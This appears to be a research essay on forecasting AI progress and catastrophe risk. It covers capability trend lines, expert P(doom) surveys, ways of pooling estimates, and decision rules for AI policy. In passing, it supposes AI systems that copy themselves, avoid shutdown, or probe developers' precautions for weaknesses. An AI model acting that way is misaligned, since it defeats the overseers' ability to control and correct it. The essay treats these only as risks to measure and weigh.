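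In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. This suggests that the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of any single model's horizon.

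In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) points out that a steady doubling time does not mean AI's ability has grown steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. The trend line is a useful regularity in one set of tasks, and nobody has a theory of why it should be straight.

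### A general index of capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

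A forecaster at the end of 2025 might have fitted a straight line to the scores of the nine reasoning models that had set a record by then. The line that best fits Epoch's published scores for those models rises by 13.1 points a year. The table compares it with the next four records and with a later one.

| Record-setting model | Line fitted to 2024–2025 | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
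| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.2 | 158.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159.0 | 161.7 | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 160.7 | 162.5 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 166.2 | 174 | +7.8 |

Over the first six months, the trend line's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for a forecast of no change from December. After eleven months, the trend line's error was nearly 8 points, equivalent to about seven months of progress at the line's rate.

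The score of 174 comes from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June, gave about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend, at the top of the interval. A result that high should be rare, but one such result does not prove that the trend has broken. At the start of September, the record was almost 3 points below the line.

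These comparisons make the trend line look a little more accurate than it should, because a forecaster in 2025 would not have had exactly these scores. As Globaia explains, Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. Such a shift is as large as most of the errors in the table.

### Which forecasts did better

Over periods of about six months to two years, simple lines through recent data did well. They were more accurate than AI 2027's superexponential curve in 2025 and than the longer METR trend in both years. This fits Gigerenzer's account of why simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones when data are scarce. The four-month line used only data from 2024 onward, much as the flu rule used only last week's data.

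But forecasters have to choose which data to ignore, and the four-month line looks best partly because the outcome is now known. In early 2025, a cautious forecaster had a good argument for the seven-month line, which was based on six years of data instead of little more than one. Gigerenzer's principle is that people should ignore more information when the future is less predictable, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether to ignore the old data or the new.

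Detailed models can also depend on the trend lines they are compared with. The AI 2027 model included METR's trend, so it could hardly have been right if the trend had been badly wrong. The model also addressed the harder question of when AI will replace programmers. METR's trend line predicts only scores on a set of tasks, and getting from those scores to a date requires further judgement.

Most of the error may lie in that step, because trend lines can be accurate about tests and still mislead people about work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Work inside a company is messier than METR's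 tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that six models, including the two with the highest index scores, all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The sample is far too small to settle the general question. The two tables of results contain nine comparisons, but all come from one industry over less than two years. A method that improves one company's models usually spreads to the others, so the results are correlated and amount to perhaps one or two independent tests. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts have not been tested, and the main prediction of AI 2027 comes due next year.

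### When the trend breaks

Extrapolating a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue, so it cannot predict when the trend will change. Five models set records on the index between March 2023 and the arrival of the first reasoning models, and a line through their scores rises by only 2.3 points a year. Extending that line gives a score of about 132 for December 2025, but the actual record was 155. Epoch later found a steeper slope of 6 points a year for models without reasoning, which would still have given a forecast that was far too low. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch reports that progress sped up on three of its four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics.

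People can expect a break in a trend and still get its timing or direction wrong. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computation they spent on a training method called reinforcement learning. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. Cotra suggests that it might never appear, because a month-long project usually splits into shorter tasks. AI agents that reliably complete two-week tasks might therefore be able to manage projects of almost any length by dividing the work.

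Detailed models can represent a cause before its effects show up in the data, which should give them an advantage over simple trend lines. The AI Futures group, which produced AI 2027, had long expected AI to accelerate its own development. Evidence of this arrived in November 2026, but their model had not predicted the size of the effect.

METR spent 11 weeks studying progress inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's internal index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

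Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, from August, had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They then moved their forecasts to 2027. Their simple extrapolations now put the automation of AI research between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their detailed model has a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate.

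The evidence for so large a revision is weaker than the precise dates suggest. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, and the 80 percent figure was explicitly a guess. At the low end, AI would have sped up progress by less than 10 percent, which would not have been surprising. The new forecasts differ by more than a year, and it will be clear fairly soon which is closest.

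Even a perfect forecast of AI research would not settle whether a catastrophe will happen. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to make advanced AI systems safe, but none of their extrapolations tests that claim.

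## Surveys and expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Most published figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for their own estimates. In September 2026, for example, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

It is hard to say what a researcher's P(doom) measures. Ramsey would have measured it by the odds at which the researcher would bet, but a ticket that pays £100 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner. Someone who expects doom could instead borrow money and promise to repay several times as much if humanity survives, but the terms they accept would also depend on how badly they want cash now. In practice, a P(doom) is the answer a person gives when asked for one. Researchers can still check whether similar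 people give similar figures and whether the figures change with the wording of the question.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, runs a widely cited survey of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues and paid participants, typically $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15 percent. The survey asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, so the median does not reflect a shared view among researchers who disagreed deeply.

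The 85 percent who did not take part might think differently from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and argued that such wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many others refused for the same reason, the median is too high.

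AI Impacts has some evidence against this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5 percent, so people with a special interest in the danger did not produce the result. This evidence doesn't show how Dietterich would have answered. When AI Impacts later asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, only 12 gave one, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

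The agreement between people who had thought about the subject and people who hadn't is also less reassuring than AI Impacts suggests. Someone who has hardly thought about a question may say 5 percent because it sounds suitably small, as a hypothetical friend does in titotal's supervolcano example. The two groups' medians could therefore match even if only one group had thought carefully about its answers.

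Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with many different estimates of P(doom), or none, could support this policy.

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave some researchers different versions of the extinction question. One version added "within the next 100 years", and its median was also 5 percent. Another asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent. A consistent person would not give the narrower question a higher probability, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so each person may have been consistent. But since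 AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the difference probably comes from the wording or from chance.

In another question, researchers divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,704 responses. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" again had a median of 5 percent, but its mean was 9 percent, even though this description seems at least as broad as the one with a mean of 16.2 percent. Respondents may have assigned less to the worst outcome because they saw four others listed with it. The mean for "extremely good" was 23 percent.

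Wording affects timelines even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median researcher in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the corresponding date in the 2023 survey was 2116. The difference between tasks and occupations does not easily explain this 69-year gap.

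The largest known effect of how the question is asked comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, where answers given as percentages were roughly a million times higher than answers given as odds ("1 in X"). A gap that size would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. The people who answered in odds had first read about rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

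AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a chance so small. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent might round it to 0 or 1 percent, but is unlikely to round it to 5 percent. Many researchers also answered 10 or 50 percent, which nobody would use to mean a minuscule chance. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, though one would expect further thought to reveal such a large mistake. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that found the effect, and that the lower answers are not necessarily better.

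These are good reasons to think that the researchers were not simply rounding up. But the argument about rounding assumes that people have a number in mind before anyone asks. If they make one up on the spot, answering in percentages may draw them towards 5%, and seeing lightning on a list of rare events may draw them towards one in a million. The experiment cannot separate these influences, because the people who answered in odds also received the list. A further experiment could separate them by giving the list to people who answer in percentages.

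Estimates also depend on who answers and what counts as a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered almost the same question as the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers. Any of these differences could have raised their estimates.

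| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 (by 2100) | 25% | 34% |

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds of questions in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, and that five still would with practical precautions. A loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, was enough to count as catastrophic. These estimates are therefore not directly comparable with the 5 percent for all time, or with the Anthropic researcher's 10 percent, which was the chance of everyone dying.

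### Sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about AI risk, which a survey cannot show. It chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between their views is not an estimate of how far experts differ in general. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on relevant subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

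Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Between the start and the end of the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. For some participants, even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4.

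Lack of effort and misunderstanding do not explain the result well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work.

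The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These views came from different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

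The Institute asked both groups to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. A question can be useful because its answer might be reassuring. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25 percent might see a 20 percent chance of a discovery that would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent. If the discovery doesn't come, they must raise their estimate to 29.7 percent to be consistent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25 percent.

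One of the best questions was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities, like copying itself and avoiding shutdown without help. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Questions on familiar topics, such as AI's effect on the economy, narrowed it less. This supports the view that evidence will not soon settle the probability of catastrophe, though the participants may have missed better questions.

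The gap narrowed much more when the Institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some sceptics also objected to being called sceptics, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

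### What people leave out of the number

Two people may also report the same belief as different probabilities, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in a 2023 post, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Some people, including many rationalists, report what their own model of the world implies, which Ngo calls following inside view norms. Others follow what he calls Knightian norms and first adjust the figure for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might put the chance of cooperation at "close to zero" under inside view norms and "20 percent" under Knightian norms.

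The adjustment can be large. Suppose two people share a model of AI that implies a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. Both think the model has a 40 percent chance of being badly wrong, and that the risk would be 10 percent if it were. Although they agree on all of this, the first reports 90 percent, while the second uses the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the Collider and reports 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 percent.

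Ngo thinks this wastes conversations. When someone announces a 90 percent chance of doom, the listener replies that nobody can predict the future so well, and they never discuss the reasons. He advises describing the model instead, for example "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", or making clear that 90 percent is an inside view. One reader replied that many critics understand perfectly well and think this is the wrong way to reason about a new technology. Others pointed out that doubting a model lowers P(doom) only if the alternative is reassuring. In the example, if the risk were 80 percent with the model wrong, the second person would report 86 percent.

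Another reader disagreed that Knightian uncertainty rules out using numbers, arguing that a P(doom) is what Knight called an estimate. The reader compared it to a regional manager visiting several coffee shops and scoring each one on how well organised it seems. The scores are subjective, but they still give some information about the shops. An opponent replied that people can always make subjective estimates, but many things can prevent those estimates from being objectively meaningful.

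Coffee shop scores are easier to check than estimates of AI catastrophe. A second manager could visit the shops, and if the two sets of scores matched, the company would have some reason to trust both. But after the sceptics and the concerned group examined the same arguments about AI, their estimates differed by a factor of 167. The reader is right that a P(doom) is an estimate and conveys how worried someone is, but that alone gives other people little reason to adopt it.

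Ngo, too, was willing to put a number on Knightian uncertainty. He thought the clearest report would have three parts, such as "20 percent yes, 20 percent no, 60 percent Knightian uncertainty". He wrote that in practice people often add the uncertain part to whichever answer they think does not bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks the burden falls on those predicting catastrophe would then say 20 percent, and a listener would take the other 80 percent for confidence that humanity will be safe.

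### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report the missing part. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, begins with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. He distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

- How likely is a star? A third of the sides you have seen have one, so you might say 1/3.
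- How confident can you be, from the evidence, that a star will come up? You know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave room for a star? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.

Both terms come from a theory that the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow:

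Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn applies this to a sceptical group and a concerned group, whose estimates he gives as 0.001 and 0.25 (0.1 and 25 percent), "250 times" apart. His endnote leads to the Forecasting Research Institute's study, where these figures match the groups' medians before the discussion. In places he describes them as probabilities of extinction, but the study's question also included collapse. Because the figures are earlier estimates from the same people who finished at 0.12 and 20 percent, they do not independently confirm the study's results.

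He then shows that the two groups could, in principle, have the same Belief in catastrophe.

| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

Here both groups see equally little evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics think they have good evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks almost nobody knows anything. The two sides should then discuss the reasons for expecting safety instead of arguing about how AI might kill everyone.

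The example depends heavily on the formula for probability, which leaves out the unknown part on the assumption that it would resemble the known part. Splitting the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes would instead give the sceptics a probability of 25 percent and the concerned group 50 percent, only twice as high. Lohn also accepts that the real groups probably differed in Belief, given the arguments they found convincing. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so the table shows only what they might have thought.

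Combining several experts' estimates raises further problems. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15 percent confident that there will be a catastrophe and another who is 20 percent confident. Their assessments can be written as [catastrophe, no catastrophe, ignorance]. If the remainder is ignorance, they are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. If the remainder is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, they are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

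In the second case the experts partly contradict each other. To combine their assessments, an analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. The products on which they agree are 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, safety and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also tries a mixed case in which the analyst considers each expert only 30 percent reliable and counts the other 70 percent as ignorance.

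| The rest of each expert's confidence is | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mostly ignorance (30 percent reliable) | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance (30 percent reliable) | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two experts can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 percent. Most of that range comes from how the analyst interprets the remaining probability, which the experts did not address. A follow-up question could settle that, but it would not settle the choice of rule, which matters most for Plausibility when the experts conflict.

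Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 percent sure of concussion. Each gives 1 percent to a brain tumour. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis they share, the rule gives it 100 percent. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who estimate P(doom) have mostly read the same arguments. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, for such cases. It gives a Belief of 0.052 in the mixed case.

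Lohn acknowledges these weaknesses. He calls the "strange and varied outcomes" an important shortcoming and describes Belief and Plausibility, like probability, as "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Experts may even be worse at estimating them, because they have had more practice with probabilities. His aim is clearer communication, which hardly requires the arithmetic. Alexander had said that anyone who wants to know what lies behind a probability can ask. Lohn wants policymakers to ask routinely. They would still request a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

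Plausibility figures need more care when presented to the public. When very little is known, Plausibility is close to 100 percent for almost any claim about the distant future, including the claim that AI will save humanity from some other disaster. Lohn thinks that alarmingly large figures may lead to more aggressive policy. If they did, governments would be responding to how little anyone knows, and that ignorance applies to AI's benefits as much as to its dangers.

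### Which average to use

Combining many experts' estimates into one figure also requires choosing an average, and experts on AI disagree so much that this choice can matter more than their opinions. The sceptics' final median was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent. The ordinary mean of these two figures is about 10 percent, but their geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting both to odds, taking the square root of their product and converting the result back to a probability, is 1.7 percent.

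For a 2022 essay contest, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument. Ignoring the disagreement between them gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent. About half the simulations gave a chance below 3 percent, and around one in twenty gave 50 percent or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

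The simulations behave this way because a low estimate shrinks a product by a larger factor than an equally distant high estimate raises it. Suppose an argument has two steps and, for each, half the experts say 20 percent and half say 80 percent. Multiplying one expert's estimate for each step gives four equally likely products of 4, 16, 16 and 64 percent. The typical result is 16 percent, well below the 25 percent from multiplying the averages (50 percent × 50 percent).

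The main objection to using 1.6 percent as the risk is that the ordinary mean of those four products is still 25 percent, so the disagreement has not made catastrophe less likely overall. Imagine 1,000 planets, half with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe and half with a 30 percent risk. About 150 would suffer one. An insurer who did not know which planet was which should base premiums on the ordinary mean, 15 percent, and would go bankrupt using the geometric mean, 2 percent. Lowering the smaller risk to 0.001 percent would hardly change the number of catastrophes, but it would cut the geometric mean to 0.2 percent.

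Bates's method also takes the estimate for each step from a different person. In the example, if the experts who say 80 percent for one step also say it for the other, the only products are 4 and 64 percent, and their mean rises to 34 percent. People who worry about one step towards an AI catastrophe may well worry about the others. Bates anticipated another objection, that a critic could keep lowering the result by adding doubtful steps. It is also debatable whether a survey answer describes a possible world at all, since a person who says 10 percent and another who says 60 may have judged the same world differently.

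In that case the geometric mean is easier to defend, which is why Lohn recommends a related method for experts who interpret shared evidence. But it would then apply to each person's overall estimate, not to 5,000 combinations that nobody believes. In ordinary forecasting, researchers can score both averages against what happened and keep the better one, but here they can only choose on principle. Bates himself warned against relying on any single average. His finding that most of the danger lies in a minority of scenarios doesn't depend on one, and it is a reason to study which scenario we are in.

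Language models may already be averaging people's opinions. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70 percent. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. About half of the variation between single answers came from models answering differently when Kauk repeated the question. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, so anyone who added the models' estimates to a survey of experts would be counting some of the same opinions twice.

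## Decision rules when probabilities are disputed

Governments and AI companies that cannot settle on one probability of catastrophe could use a decision rule that works with a range of probabilities, or with none. Economists have proposed many such rules since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice that expected-value calculation handles badly.

### Ellsberg's urns and the worst case

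Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and a second holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Ellsberg noticed that many people would rather bet on the first urn when black wins, and also when white wins. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that black has less than a 50 percent chance in the second urn, and the other implies the same for white, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

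Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. It breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, so anyone who accepts that principle has to call it irrational. Experiments have confirmed the pattern, although Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned ambiguity aversion into a decision rule. A person lists all the probabilities they consider reasonable, calculates the expected value of each option under each one, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone who thinks the chance of drawing black from the second urn is between 30 and 70 percent would value a bet on either colour at 30 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent for the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than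 Savage's, chooses as if following this rule.

In 2014, Soares argued with an advocate of Knightian uncertainty who defended this rule with an example about a possibly biased coin. All anyone knows is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on either side costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins.

| Bets accepted | Average result if heads has a 0.4 chance | Average result if heads has a 0.6 chance |
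|---|---|---|
| Heads only | −6 cents | +16 cents |
| Tails only | +16 cents | −6 cents |
| Both | +10 cents | +10 cents |

A person who follows the worst-case rule refuses each bet alone but accepts the pair, which guarantees 10 cents. Someone who assigned any single probability to heads would accept at least one of the bets alone. A person following the rule may therefore miss a sure gain if the bets are offered separately, but does not suffer a sure loss, as the victim of a Dutch book does.

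Refusing the bet can be wise when the person offering it knows which way the coin is biased, but a Bayesian would allow for that too. Soares objects in *Knightian uncertainty* that followers of the rule act as if some of their uncertainty will always resolve against them, however favorable the world turns out to be. That assumption is odd for a coin but more reasonable for an AI system that might search for weaknesses in its developers' precautions.

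Soares also argues that the rule does not make people cautious in the ordinary sense. He imagines two boxes with two drawers each, where you must choose a drawer without knowing which box you face.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average +$3) | +$2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average +$5) | +$10 |

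The lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so people who follow the worst-case rule choose A and lose $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares would put caution into the values instead, by counting a loss of $1,000 as worse than the dollar figure suggests. But followers of the rule can do the same, and they would then avoid drawer A too. The example shows that the rule can't replace ordinary risk aversion, and its defenders can accept that. Soares grants that the rule can be a useful heuristic for humans, who tend to be overconfident.

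A more serious objection is that the rule can make people avoid free information. Suppose that a second coin, which everyone knows is fair, will decide whether you are offered the bet on heads or the bet on tails. If you must accept or refuse before the toss, accepting is worth 5 cents on average, whatever the first coin's bias:

(½ × −6) + (½ × 16) = 5

A follower of the rule therefore accepts. But if they see the toss first, they face a single bet with a worst case of −6 cents and refuse it, so they would pay up to 5 cents not to look. A government that used this rule could have reason to turn down a free study of AI risk.

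One reply is that people should choose a complete plan before learning anything and then keep to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning program that does this automatically. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the program keeps a record of the reward its plan would have received in them and counts this when it compares options.

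Suppose the person is offered the bet on heads. Accepting it completes a plan worth 5 cents under either bias. Refusing it leaves a plan with only the tails bet, which the person would have taken had the fair coin landed the other way. That plan is worth 8 cents if heads has a 0.4 chance, but −3 cents if heads has a 0.6 chance. Because 5 cents is better than the worst case of −3, the person accepts the bet and no longer has a reason to avoid looking.

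This method removes the inconsistency, but it lets a bet that nobody offered influence the decision. According to Hill, other defenders accept that the rule has awkward consequences when people learn over time, but argue that its better treatment of thin evidence outweighs them. Some philosophers doubt even that advantage. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is ever desirable.

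Another difficulty is deciding which probabilities belong in the range. If people who know nothing about the second urn include every probability from 0 to 100 percent, the rule tells them to bet on drawing black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones rather than from the second urn. The usual reply is that they should include only the probabilities they take seriously. But Hill explains that the range then reflects both what people believe and how much they dislike uncertainty. If a panel of experts tells a government that the risk from AI is between 1 and 10 percent, the government can't tell whether the panel knows a lot or just tolerates uncertainty. Governments usually ask experts for facts and make the value judgements themselves, which is harder when a single range contains both.

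### Three policies for AI

An invented problem shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a government has three options, and AI is either safe or dangerous, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe if developers took no precautions. The government's choice does not affect whether AI is safe or dangerous, so these two possibilities can serve as states in Savage's sense. The scores are in arbitrary units.

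| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 8 | −300 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected values are:

proceed = 10 − 1,010p

proceed with safeguards = 8 − 308p

pause = 0

Proceeding is best if p is below about 0.3 percent, safeguards are best from there to about 2.6 percent, and pausing is best above that. People who agree on every score can therefore favour different policies if they disagree about p.

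Suppose the government will say only that p is between 0.1 and 25 percent, the initial median estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. It could then apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule or the minimax regret rule, which picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across that range. A policy's regret at a given probability is the difference between its expected value and that of the best policy. At 0.1 percent, the regret of pausing is 8.99, because proceeding scores 8.99 and pausing scores 0.

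| Policy | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 25% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8.99 | −242.5 | 242.5 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 7.69 | −69 | 69 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 8.99 |

Both rules favour pausing. A government that found them too pessimistic could instead take a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested. Safeguards would then rank above a pause only if the best case received at least about 90 percent of the weight.

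A simpler method is to set a floor and reject any policy whose expected value might fall below it. A floor of −100 rules out only the policy of proceeding, so the government needs another basis for choosing between safeguards and a pause. The definition of the floor also matters, because a floor of −100 on actual outcomes would rule out safeguards too, which score −300 if AI is dangerous.

If the range is collapsed into one number, the decision still depends on the averaging method. The ordinary mean of 0.1 and 25 percent is about 12.6 percent, which favours a pause, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8 percent, which favours safeguards.

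These answers depend heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pause | Pause |
| The range is 0.1 to 4 percent | Pause | Safeguards |
| The range is 0.1 to 2 percent | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Safeguards limit the loss to 20 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

As the top of the range rises from 2 percent, the worst-case rule switches from safeguards to a pause at 2.6 percent, and minimax regret makes the same switch at 5.5 percent. The bottom of the range makes no difference here under the worst-case rule. Whoever persuades the government to include the highest figure therefore has most of the influence, and people who disagree about P(doom) end up arguing over which estimates are respectable enough to include.

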